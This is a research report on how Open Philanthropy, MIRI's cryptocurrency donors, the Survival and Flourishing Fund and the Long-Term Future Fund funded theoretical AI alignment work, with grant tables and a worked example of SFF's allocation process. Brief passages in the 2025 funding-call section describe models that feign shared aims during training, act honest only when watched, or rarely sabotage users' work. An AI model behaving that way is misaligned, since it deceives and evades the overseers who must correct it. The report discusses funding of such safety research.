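Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, gave a different explanation for its low spending on technical research. A critic had guessed that it had perhaps one full-time grantmaker in the area. Favaloro replied that a shortage of grantmakers, due partly to difficulty hiring them, had indeed held back technical grants over the previous year or two. But he also said that when the team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised at how few excellent projects were ready to fund. He had already hired some junior staff and was preparing an open call.

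A shortage of grantmakers probably hurts theory more than experiments. Dewey had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda alone. A team of one or two people could not do that for every applicant, and an unfamiliar mathematical proposal is easy to put aside.

### Where theory stood in the 2025 call

Favaloro's team announced the new call on 6 February 2025 in a post listed on Jake Mendel's LessWrong page. In Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), the team expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and applicants started with a 300-word statement.

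The call covered 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy named eight as favourites and warned that proposals in three would face a high bar. It advised anyone choosing between several areas to avoid those three. For seven of its favourites, it mainly wanted experiments on language models. In one of these, researchers would study when a model pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can pursue another goal later.

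The remaining favourite area was meant for theorists. In its guide to the areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) asked for ways to estimate the probability of very rare misbehaviour. If a model sabotages its user's work once in 10 million conversations, a tester who samples a million conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no sabotage. At that rate, a company that handles 100 million conversations a day would have about ten cases daily.

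Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, had studied ways to estimate the probability of the rare event without observing it. In one family of methods, a researcher records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to that data, and calculates how often the distribution would produce the bad output. Open Philanthropy suggested trying the methods first on events common enough to count directly, so that researchers could compare each estimate with the true rate. It called this one of its favourite topics for people with strong theoretical backgrounds.

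Another theoretical area, the study of inductive biases, had neither a star nor a dagger. Inductive biases are the tendencies that make training settle on one solution when many would fit the data equally well. For example, an honest network and one that acts honest only while someone is checking could get identical scores in training, and theorists would like to predict which one training will produce. One idea is that training may favour solutions that need little computation. That could count against deception, because a deceptive network has to work out when to pretend as well as how to do its task. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether such ideas have any counterpart in realistic descriptions of training.

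Open Philanthropy set strict conditions for this area. Theorists had to avoid relying heavily on assumptions that would fail in realistic settings and check that real networks didn't commonly violate their claims. Logical induction would not have met these conditions. Open Philanthropy also preferred theorists to test their ideas regularly, first in small models and then, as early as possible, in real language models.

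Open Philanthropy placed agent foundations in an area marked with a dagger and called "Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI". Most of that area was not mathematical. Open Philanthropy wanted people who knew the field well to write about how AI systems might come to cause a catastrophe, whether existing research agendas would work, and when people could safely hand alignment research over to AI systems. It then said it "may also be interested" in research on the nature of agency. The questions it listed were close to MIRI's: how to identify an agent, which superintelligent minds would keep their goals when they reflected on them, and whether an AI system might represent its goals separately from its beliefs. One of the writers it cited was Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*.

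Open Philanthropy required applicants for agency research to have a strong record of progress in philosophically difficult subjects. It preferred proposals that connected to experiments, such as testing a method for identifying agents in a simulated world where something like agency emerges. It observed that progress in understanding agency had been extremely difficult and "divorced from real-world AI systems", though it said this was partly because the research concerned powerful systems that did not yet exist.

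Another dagger marked entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, which could also include theory. The last dagger marked attempts to design language models that are easier for people to understand. Applicants in that area had to plan to build a working model, so the high bar did not apply only to theorists.

Mendel, Max Nadeau and Favaloro also posted the guide on LessWrong, as *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI safety*. One commenter there objected to the selection on other grounds. The commenter was excited about the call but sad that it put so little emphasis on how to build an AI system that does what its developer intends. Only the search for better ways to prevent a model's worst behaviour seemed directly relevant to that, and the commenter didn't expect much from the dagger area for new approaches. The commenter wasn't asking for more theory, and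 an experimentalist could have made the same complaint.

### Preference, quality or staff

Open Philanthropy stated a preference for experiments on current models, but it did not oppose theory in general. In the guide, it said that wherever possible it was more sensible to answer questions about today's language models by experiment than "by doing math or theorizing". It added that experiments can't settle some questions, such as what a model would do on every possible input, and that theory might become more necessary as AI systems grew more capable and less trustworthy. In the call itself, it wrote that safety techniques for systems far beyond human level seemed to require fundamental research towards "a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave, a view Soares could have shared.

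Open Philanthropy based its high bar on a judgement about past results. It wrote that conceptual research had historically exerted "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", meaning that the research attracted thoughtful people who then made little progress. It used the same words about language models designed to be easier to understand. This judgement is close to the 2016 advisors' view that MIRI had made limited progress, and Todd's remark suggests that most agent foundations proposals did fall short. But a funder that advises people to choose another topic will also receive fewer proposals, so a lack of grants after February 2025 would be weak evidence that theorists had applied and been rejected.

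Open Philanthropy was short of staff and of people who could judge theory, and hiring quickly solved only the first problem. By 2025 the technical team had grown, and it made more than $150 million in grants that year, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from MATS, a research training programme. Open Philanthropy said that its list of areas was biased towards what its evaluators knew, and admitted that it might lack the expertise to tell useful conceptual proposals from misguided ones. The MATS page names two programme officers, Nadeau and Mendel. Nadeau had worked on machine learning robustness and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, and Mendel had been a research scientist at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models.

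In 2016 Open Philanthropy had also admitted uncertainty, but treated it as a reason to give MIRI money. In 2025, it responded to its difficulty in judging conceptual work by demanding more from applicants, which is much harder on a theorist whose work few people understand. Either response is defensible. A small grant to a neglected group costs little if the group turns out to be wrong, but a funder that can't tell good proposals from bad will waste money once dozens of people apply.

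The shortage Favaloro described can explain why Open Philanthropy made few technical grants of any kind in the years before the call, but not fully why it added the dagger after it had started hiring and had $40 million to spend. Doubts that the work was tractable seem to have mattered more, and without specialists on staff, it would have been hard to overturn them with a good proposal.

### Coefficient Giving in 2026

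Money became much less scarce after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reported committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 across technical AI safety, security and work to develop the field. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 and had committed $352 million in August alone. It also launched Project Tailwind to encourage more ambitious new AI safety initiatives, which could involve either theory or experiments.

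One of its open calls in 2026 was for developing the field. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) advertised it to science faculty in March and described projects that would help new people start working on the risks of transformative AI. The MATS page mentions future technical calls, and the junior grantmakers it was recruiting might help write one.

Theorists can at least apply to an open call. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field's funders, reports that Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research instead of through applications. If so, a theorist's chances of getting a grant there depend heavily on whether the funder's staff look for theory.

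Good Ventures' preferences may also matter less than they did in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation more than doubled the amount it directed from other donors during 2025, which gave grantmakers more money for work that Good Ventures would not fund.

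## How did cryptocurrency donations change MIRI's dependence on foundations?

In May 2021 two cryptocurrency holders gave MIRI about $20 million, more than Open Philanthropy's four general support grants combined. MIRI then held no fundraiser until December 2025. For most of that time it did not need a foundation's approval to keep operating, but its income had come to depend on a few rich individuals and on the price of cryptocurrency.

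### The first boom, in 2017

Jed McCaleb, the creator of the payment network Ripple, made an early gift to MIRI of about $500,000 in Ripple's currency, XRP. According to CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*, this was MIRI's largest single contribution at the time. MIRI did not plan to convert all of it to dollars immediately, so the gift's final value depended on XRP's market price.

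The gifts of 2017 were larger and came mostly in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and in bitcoin. MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) reported that an anonymous Ethereum investor unexpectedly gave $1.01 million on 30 May. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor and co-founder of Ethereum, gave ether worth $763,970 near the end of that year's December fundraiser. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reported that the fundraiser brought in $2.5 million, twice its highest target, and that 66% of this was in cryptocurrency.

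Cryptocurrency made up 42% of contributions to MIRI over the whole of 2017, according to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019). ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which compiles figures from MIRI's tax filings, lists $5.8 million in contributions for that year. Cryptocurrency donors therefore gave about $2.5 million, twice what Open Philanthropy paid MIRI that October.

MIRI used the money to grow. It had planned to spend about $2.8 million in 2018 but spent $3.75 million. The extra money went to recruitment workshops, better-paid internships, a larger office and raises for staff on below-market salaries. By 2019 its spending was nearly three times the 2017 level.

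Cryptocurrency giving fell to 23% of contributions in 2018, even though a second anonymous Ethereum investor gave $1.02 million that year. Token prices had dropped by the December fundraiser, and MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) attributed only about 6% of the money raised to cryptocurrency holders. A year later, MIRI raised $601,000 against a goal of $1 million. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reported that some donors were explicitly waiting for a better ether price before giving again. MIRI had also begun keeping most of its research private, which likely contributed to the shortfall because several donors objected or felt unable to judge work they couldn't read.

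The first cryptocurrency boom probably left MIRI more dependent on Open Philanthropy, because it helped create a payroll that ordinary donors could not cover. In 2020 Open Philanthropy paid MIRI $4.38 million, about 57% of the contributions in MIRI's tax filing.

### The gifts of May 2021

The anonymous investor from May 2017 returned with a much larger gift of 3,001 MKR. These tokens give holders a vote in running MakerDAO, which issues a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829 and announced in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* that the investor had become its largest supporter ever. Buterin gave 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159. At the time, he was donating much of the proceeds from selling joke currencies that their creators had sent him without being asked.

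The two gifts add up to $19,970,988, about $5.4 million more than Open Philanthropy's four grants.

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), published five months earlier, explained that MIRI had skipped its winter fundraiser because its main research programme was in transition and it wanted firmer plans before making its case to donors. A foundation would probably also have waited for those plans before giving.

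The anonymous investor's one condition was that MIRI spend no more than $2.5 million of the token money in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024. The remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025.

The limit seems to have had little effect on what MIRI could do. At the end of 2021, MIRI could not yet use about $13.1 million of the gift, but it had net assets of $29.6 million. That left roughly $16.5 million available, about three times what it spent in 2022. The limit would have mattered if MIRI had tried to double or triple in size immediately, and it also reserved some money for 2025.

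### How many years the gifts bought

The figures below come from the tax filings, except for the shortfall, which is a calculation. The shortfall is the amount by which MIRI's spending would have exceeded its income, including investment income, without the two gifts.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Shortfall without the 2021 gifts | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.6 million | $7.7 million | None | $9.6 million |
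| 2021 | $25.8 million | $6.8 million | $1.2 million | $29.6 million |
| 2022 | $1.6 million | $5.3 million | $3.4 million | $23.8 million |
| 2023 | $1.2 million | $6.9 million | $5.0 million | $19.7 million |
| 2024 | $0.6 million | $6.5 million | $5.0 million | $15.2 million |

By the simplest estimate, the $20.0 million in gifts would cover 3.1 years of MIRI's spending, which averaged about $6.4 million a year from 2021 to 2024. Using MIRI's 2021 budget forecast of $6 million to $7.5 million instead gives 2.7 to 3.3 years.

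But MIRI had other income, so the gifts lasted longer than that. Its shortfalls from 2021 to 2024 total $14.6 million, which leaves about $5.3 million of the gifts for 2025. MIRI expected its reserves to fall by about $6 million that year, from $16 million to $10 million. By this estimate, the gifts ran out near the end of 2025, after almost five years. The expected $10 million is also close to the $9.6 million that MIRI had at the end of 2020, before either gift, which supports the estimate.

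The five-year figure slightly overstates what the gifts paid for. Open Philanthropy's last payment, due in 2021, was large enough to cover most of that year's spending, and some of the later investment income came from the gifts themselves. Three years is the better measure of what the two donors paid for, although MIRI could go five years without a fundraiser.

If Open Philanthropy paid on schedule, its share of the contributions MIRI received fell from 57% in 2020 to about 17% in 2021. It apparently gave nothing after that. Without the 2021 cryptocurrency gifts, MIRI would have entered 2022 with less than two years' spending in reserve and no further support from its largest funder. It would have had to find another funder or shrink.

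### The return to fundraising

MIRI planned a fundraiser for late 2024 but dropped it. In its year-end update, MIRI (2024) explained that its $16 million would last just over two years, partly because it kept most of its reserves in stocks and bonds, which had risen. It was less sure about later years because it did not know how many of the people who had funded its alignment research in 2019 would pay for the policy and communications work that had since replaced most of that research.

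In December 2025, MIRI held a fundraiser with a goal of $6 million. It had $10 million and wanted $16 million in reserve, enough for two years at the roughly $8 million it expected to spend in 2026 (MIRI, 2025). It had become more cautious since its previous fundraiser, when MIRI (2019) considered 1.25 to 1.5 years of reserves "exactly where we want to be". By that standard, $10 million would already have been enough.

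The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million from other donors, money MIRI would not have received without their donations. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, almost a third of it on the last day, and the match brought the total to $3.4 million. More than half of the donors were new, though they gave only 38% of the money. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) calls this the strongest result in MIRI's history. That is true only with the match included, because donors gave about $2.2 million in 2017 before a $300,000 match from a group of professional poker players.

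In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the goal, and shortly after, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. These gifts, the fundraiser and the expected $10 million total about $26 million, enough for more than three years at the planned budget.

Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, had stopped funding MIRI by 2024, and the new $10 million gift does not appear to have been a foundation grant. MIRI credited it to Moskovitz by name. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated on 30 April 2026, lists $15.9 million in total support from Open Philanthropy, which is too little to include both the earlier grants and the new gift. MIRI did not give Moskovitz's reasons.

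### What the money was for by 2026

By 2026 MIRI was mainly trying to persuade the public and governments to stop the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so that year's gifts should not be counted as support for agent foundations. Its biggest project of 2025 was a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which cost MIRI much more than it earned. Its governance team had drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence and was studying how governments might monitor the computer chips involved.

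MIRI's 2026 budget included about $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. The research figure included most of the governance work, so it doesn't show how much was for alignment theory. MIRI said it still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research" but gave no figure.

The 2021 gifts are harder to classify. MIRI announced them as contributions to its research programme, but it had begun to scale back alignment research a few months before they arrived. Its tax filings for 2023 and 2024 still list Scott Garrabrant and Benya Fallenstein, two theorists whose papers Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016, among its best-paid staff. Some of the cryptocurrency money therefore probably paid for agent foundations research, although the filings don't divide salaries by type of research. By 2023 the money was also helping to pay for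 MIRI's move into policy, which MIRI did not have to justify to a grantmaker.

### How independent the gifts made MIRI

MIRI reported no conditions on what research it could do with either of the 2021 gifts. Open Philanthropy's large grants were also for general support, but Open Philanthropy had reviewed MIRI's papers and made the 2017 grant conditional on other fundraising. The cryptocurrency donors published no assessment, and the token money came with a five-year schedule that didn't need renewal.

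Large private gifts also made it easier for MIRI to keep its research secret. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* thought secrecy might be reasonable for an organisation that relied on large private donors, but a poor strategy for raising substantial sums from the public. The commenter wanted a list of several years' outputs and costs. MIRI's smaller donors had made much the same complaint in 2019.

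The drawback was that new gifts tended to come when token prices were high. MIRI said that weak cryptocurrency markets during much of the last quarter of 2025 might have reduced giving to its fundraiser. It added that donors with cryptocurrency wealth had historically given it substantial support "during boom years". Two booms are not much evidence, especially as the anonymous investor alone gave $16.6 million across both. But the connection is hard to dismiss, because donors told MIRI in 2019 that they were waiting for the ether price to recover.

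MIRI sold the MakerDAO tokens and held most of its reserves in stocks and bonds, which protected its existing money from a fall in token prices. It could not protect future gifts this way, and it could hardly plan around them. Open Philanthropy had told MIRI in 2017 how much to expect for the next three years, but Buterin's 2021 gift came as a surprise.

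## Did Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund keep funding conceptual work?

Jaan Tallinn kept funding conceptual research through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), but from 2021 most of SFF's money went to other things. SFF supported MIRI in 2020 but gave it no general support in 2022 or 2023. By 2025 SFF was funding several independent researchers in agent foundations and giving to MIRI again, though MIRI had by then turned mainly to policy.

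SFF is a much smaller funder than Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* puts SFF's grants since 2019 at a little over $152 million, less than half of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 alone.

### Which theorists received grants

The table compares the grants most clearly for conceptual work with prominent grants for experiments and policy in the same rounds. It leaves out the second half of 2021. The totals through 2023 come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and those for 2023 also include money from the Future of Life Institute. The totals for 2024 and 2025 are the sums recommended in each round.

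| Round | Total | Conceptual research | Experiments and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | $2.0 million | Median Group $170,000; Topos Institute $150,000 | Ought $250,000 |
| Early 2020 | $1.8 million | MIRI $340,000 | The Future Society $160,000 |
| Late 2020 | $3.6 million | MIRI $543,000; Topos $295,000; Median Group $98,000 | CHAI $779,000 (also theory) |
| Early 2021 | $9.8 million | Andrew Critch at CHAI $898,000 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience $1,013,000; David Krueger's group $1,000,000 |
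| Early 2022 | $8.1 million | ALTER $400,000; Topos $397,000; Median Group $250,000 | Redwood Research $1,274,000; Centre for Long-Term Resilience $908,000 |
| Late 2022 | $10 million | Topos $653,000; impossibility proofs $170,000 | FAR AI $524,000 |
| Early 2023 | $21 million | PIBBSS $460,000; Topos $69,000 | Alignment Research Center's testing team $3,247,000; FAR AI $3,091,000; Redwood $1,098,000 |
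| Late 2023 | $21.3 million | Orthogonal $713,000; ALTER $339,900; James Payor $266,000; PIBBSS $186,000 | FAR AI $877,000 |
| 2024 | $19.0 million | Topos $213,000; Sam Eisenstat $103,000; MIRI $54,000 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund $1,621,000; Centre for Long-Term Resilience $1,083,000 |
| 2025 | $34.3 million | PIBBSS $1,014,000; Eisenstat $593,000; John Wentworth $258,000; Topos $220,000 | AI Policy Institute $1,635,000; RAND $1,022,000; FAR AI $919,000 |

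Almost all of these grants were for general support, so the theory column is an upper limit on theory funding for some recipients. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) and most later lists include the Topos Institute, a mathematics institute much of whose work has little to do with AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) also funded ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit that has supported mathematical alignment research alongside other projects.

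MIRI was one of the main recipients of Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grants in 2020. It received $340,000 in that year's first round, nearly a fifth of the total. According to SFF's *SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020), Tallinn gave $280,000 of this, SFF itself $20,000, and Jed McCaleb, the early cryptocurrency donor to MIRI, the other $40,000. SFF's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists Tallinn as the only funder of MIRI's next grant.

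The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists no general support for MIRI, and neither do the four lists for 2022 and 2023. Some of these lists do name MIRI, but only as the recipient of money for AI Impacts, the forecasting project it housed. SFF gave no reason for the gap, and MIRI may not have applied. If it did apply after 2021, its cryptocurrency gifts would have counted against it, since an organisation with large reserves benefits less from another $500,000 than one with very little.

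The largest grant that may have paid for theory was $2,179,000 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in late 2022. At the time, ARC employed both theorists and a team that tested language models for dangerous abilities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists the purpose only as general support, so the sum cannot be divided between the two. Six months later, the Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) listed ARC's testing team as the recipient of $3.2 million. That team, FAR AI and Redwood Research all experiment on trained models, and together they received $7.4 million. Topos and PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other disciplines into alignment, received $529,000.

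Theorists did better later in 2023, mostly through Lightspeed Grants, a separate process whose largest funder was also Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published both sets of grants together. Orthogonal, a small agent foundations organisation, got $438,000 from Lightspeed and $275,000 from SFF. Lightspeed also gave $100,400 for a project called "Jha Agent Foundations Research" and $9,000 for a hackathon on the foundations of agency.

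### How SFF turns opinions into grants

SFF chooses grants through the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Recommenders, usually six until 2023 and twelve since, evaluate the applications. Tallinn specifies how much he values deferring to each recommender, which determines how much of his money each one directs.

A developer of the software described the recommenders' role in a reply to *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*. Recommenders start by marking which proposals they want to investigate and disclosing conflicts of interest, and the other recommenders vote on whether anyone should be recused. Each recommender then draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good they think each additional dollar would do. The software doesn't allow a curve to rise, so the second $100,000 can never be rated as worth more than the first.

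An algorithm then goes through the recommenders in turn, each time giving some of that recommender's money to the applicant for whom the next dollar is worth most according to the recommender's curves. The recommenders review the result, discuss their disagreements and redraw their curves, and the algorithm runs again. After their last meeting, Tallinn can still adjust the amounts.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each have $200,000 to award in blocks of $100,000. Only Ann sees any value in the theory group. Each cell lists the values of an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

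| Applicant | Ann | Ben | Cara | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 9, 7, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3.0, 2.3, 0.7 |
| Testing lab | 5, 4, 2 | 9, 8, 4 | 7, 6, 3 | 7.0, 6.0, 3.0 |
| Policy group | 4, 3, 1 | 6, 5, 3 | 9, 8, 4 | 6.3, 5.3, 2.7 |

On the first turn, Ann funds the theory group, Ben the testing lab and Cara the policy group. On the second turn, Ann compares the second blocks for the theory group (7), the lab (4) and the policy group (3), and funds the theory group again. Ben and Cara also fund the same groups as before. Each applicant ends up with $200,000.

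Now suppose the same three people sit on a committee that funds only what its average member rates above 5. The testing lab and the policy group still get $200,000 each. The theory group gets nothing, because its first block averages 3, and the committee leaves $200,000 unspent. Ann's opinion of the theory group hasn't changed, but under this rule it has no effect. (Open Philanthropy's committee had no such threshold, because it averaged the sums its members proposed.)

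SFF says it designed the system to favour "funding things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and it warns readers not to take its lists of grants as the group's average opinion.

It's also risky to read a zero on these lists as a rejection. Suppose Ben had rated the theory group's first $100,000 at 10, higher than Ann did, and anything beyond that at 0. The lists would still show him giving it nothing, because Ann had already paid the first $100,000 before his first turn. Something similar may have happened to Orthogonal in late 2023. The S-Process recommended no money for it, but SFF had already entered Lightspeed's grants into the calculation to avoid funding anyone twice.

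### A preference for theory, or room for a minority?

From 2024, SFF published separate figures for different groups of recommenders, which makes it easier to see who supported theory. Six people worked on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. SFF also added a simulated recommender whose curves are the average of everyone else's.

The 2024 results closely resemble Ann's case. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the recommendations for MIRI, Topos and Eisenstat, an agent foundations researcher, came entirely from the Freedom Track. The Main Track and the simulated average included nothing for them. The Main Track's recommenders were willing to fund mathematics, though, and supplied all of the $343,000 for Timaeus, which applies mathematical theory to neural networks, and most of the $197,000 for ARC, which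 had by then separated from its testing team.

Support for agent foundations was broader in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes six recipients who clearly belong to the field:

- Eisenstat's research programme, $593,000
- John Wentworth, $258,000
- the Agent Foundations Field Network, $244,000 in two grants
- David Lorell, $230,000
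- James Payor, $202,000
- the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, $140,000

The recommended total for these grants was about $1.67 million, a little under 5% of the round. The Main Track supplied $634,000, the Freedom Track $691,000, and the simulated average $342,000. The simulated average's contribution was nearly 10% of its total, about twice the share that either track gave. If only one person had strongly favored these grants, that money would probably have gone elsewhere.

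That evidence has two weaknesses. A single very high rating can raise an average, and two of the six Main Track recommenders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, came from MIRI. Soares had argued for this kind of research for years. Their presence also makes MIRI's $1,607,000 grant hard to interpret. Most of the grant matched other donors' gifts, and only $46,000 came from the Main Track, possibly because the two had to recuse themselves.

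Tallinn influences which grants are made by choosing the recommenders and how much weight each one gets. In late 2022 they included Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists Beth Barnes, who went on to lead ARC's testing team, and other panels have included forecasters and writers. If Tallinn had mainly wanted to protect theory, he would have chosen narrower panels.

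Tallinn's published priorities don't bind the recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The *SFF-2020-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2020) directed applicants to his own statement of what he wanted to fund. According to SFF's home page, as reproduced by the grants directory Granted AI, such priorities play "a guiding role", but recommenders can support work outside them and sometimes do. A grant to a theorist is therefore weak evidence that Tallinn asked for theory. His largest direct gift on these lists was $1 million in 2023 to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for which the S-Process had recommended $223,000. Because the gift was general support and the group also works on neural networks, it doesn't show whether he wanted to fund theory.

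SFF's grants look more like the result of a process that lets a minority of recommenders get a project funded than of a preference for theory. After 2020, SFF repeatedly gave more to experimental or policy groups than to any agent foundations recipient. But this process only helps theorists if some recommenders understand their work, and Tallinn kept appointing people who did. Open Philanthropy, by its own account, may have lacked staff who could tell good conceptual proposals from bad ones.

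The reviewer the developer was answering thought SFF did a "great job overall" but handled individuals poorly, because its application was long and its recommenders had little time to read dozens of technical proposals. The developer pointed to speculation grants, which SFF makes before the main round ends, based on the judgement of people who try to predict what the recommenders will favour. The individual theorists in the 2025 round, Wentworth, Lorell and Payor, were awarded $540,000 this way, about three-quarters of what they were due to receive, compared with about a fifth across the whole round.

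### The move towards policy after 2023

SFF shifted towards policy, although it had funded policy work from the start. Groups that work mainly on law, government policy or diplomacy received about 18% of the early 2021 round, mostly through one grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank then called Alpenglow. They received less than 10% in early 2023, about a third in 2024 and at least a quarter in 2025. These are rough shares, because many groups do several kinds of work. Their funding rose from $1.7 million in early 2021 to about $9 million in 2025, not counting the grant to MIRI.

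The experimental groups lost more from this shift than the theorists did. ARC's testing team, which became the independent organisation METR, received $3.2 million in early 2023, $204,000 in 2024 and $548,000 in 2025. FAR AI's grants fell from $3.1 million in early 2023 to $919,000 in 2025, and Redwood did not appear on either of the last two lists. Exceptions included the $1.1 million recommended in 2025 for Palisade Research, which runs experiments on what AI systems might do if they escaped control.

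SFF gives no reason for the smaller experimental grants. Open Philanthropy's spending may partly explain them, since by 2025 it had a larger technical team and a stated preference for experiments. A recommender who expects another funder to pay for a testing lab has good reason to assign a low value to funding it through SFF. The same reasoning would favour agent foundations, which had few other large funders.

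The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to continue on a similar scale in 2026, with an estimated $20 million to $40 million across its main round and three new themed rounds. It set aside $10 million to $20 million of this for the Main Track, again with six recommenders.

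## What did the Long-Term Future Fund, the FTX Future Fund and other private grantmakers pay for?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) kept funding individual researchers in agent foundations after 2020, usually with grants of less than $50,000 that lasted a year or less. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund awarded $1.5 million to one mathematics professor for alignment theory. The fund collapsed later that year.

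According to EA Funds, the charity project that ran it, LTFF made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. Most of its managers did research or ran organisations in the field and spent less than half their time on grants. They often published their reasons for funding a project under their own names.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was already funding theory before GPT-3. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decision* (2019) lists an unrestricted $50,000 for MIRI and $30,000 for Alexander Turner, who was working towards a thesis on "Limited Agent Foundations".

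### Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth

Vanessa Kosoy is trying to use learning theory, the study of what an algorithm can learn from limited data, to build a mathematical theory of general AI and its alignment. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) records a $100,000 grant for this work. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, admitted that he did not fully understand her agenda. He knew some of her other research and her criticism of other people's, but he relied on references from researchers at MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere to judge the agenda. Almost all of them thought her approach was worth pursuing, though not all thought it was the most promising one. Habryka was more excited about this grant than any other in the round, partly because he had had great difficulty finding technical researchers he wanted to fund.

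LTFF gave Kosoy another $100,000 in April 2023, which covered half of her stipend for two years, and MIRI paid the other half (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Habryka had still found nobody who could explain the agenda to him in a fairly straightforward way. He guessed that its main effect would be to expose mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works, which would help other researchers choose between approaches. He warned that he was largely deferring to other people and did not much trust this prediction.

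Open Philanthropy had faced a similar problem with MIRI in 2016 and organised a long technical review. Checking references takes much less work, but in a small field the referees are often colleagues. MIRI researchers vouched for Kosoy, and MIRI later paid half of her stipend. That makes their opinion less independent, but it also shows that MIRI was willing to spend its own money on her work.

LTFF's managers could judge experiments more directly. Matthew Gray recommended $195,000 for Leap Laboratories, a new interpretability organisation, mainly because its founder had helped discover some strange behaviour in language models. He liked interpretability research because it was "grounded in a way that makes it easy to verify and replicate". LTFF also funded Kosoy's agenda, although it was not easy to verify or replicate in this way.

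The managers agreed more easily on John Wentworth's work. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists a $35,000 grant for him to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is roughly the idea that very different minds will arrive at many of the same high-level concepts because there are only a few good ways to summarise the world. For example, someone across the room from a tank of gas can predict most of what matters about it from its temperature and pressure, without knowing the positions of its molecules. If the hypothesis is true, an AI system may have concepts that correspond to human ones, and its designers might be able to use them to specify its goals.

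Four of the six managers gave Wentworth's application the highest possible score. In September 2022 LTFF gave him $180,000 for a year of research on applications of the idea. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later gave him a grant too.

### The smaller grants

Bergal and colleagues also list many smaller grants. The table shows those from January 2022 to April 2023 that most clearly supported agent foundations or closely related theory.

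| Researcher | Purpose | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | Applications of natural abstraction, one year | September 2022 | $180,000 |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Learning-theoretic agenda, half of a two-year stipend | April 2023 | $100,000 |
| Daniel Herrmann | PhD on embedded agency | October 2022 | $64,000 |
| Tamsin Leake | Formal alignment and agent foundations, six months | February 2023 | $30,000 |
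| Matt MacDermott | Agent foundations, three months | March 2023 | $24,000 |
| Matthias Georg Mayer | Finding meaningful concepts in computational systems, six months | November 2022 | $24,000 |
| Johannes C. Mayer | Defining goals and wanting for computational systems, six months | November 2022 | $24,000 |
| Steve Petersen | The nature of agency | August 2022 | $20,815 |
| Anonymous | Language models, agent foundations and alignment, three months | April 2023 | $14,019 |
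| Alfred Harwood | Geometric rationality and decision theory, six months | April 2023 | $11,000 |
| Alex Altair | A framework of optimisation | February 2023 | $8,000 |
| Viktoria Malyasova | Studying infra-Bayesianism | July 2022 | $4,400 |

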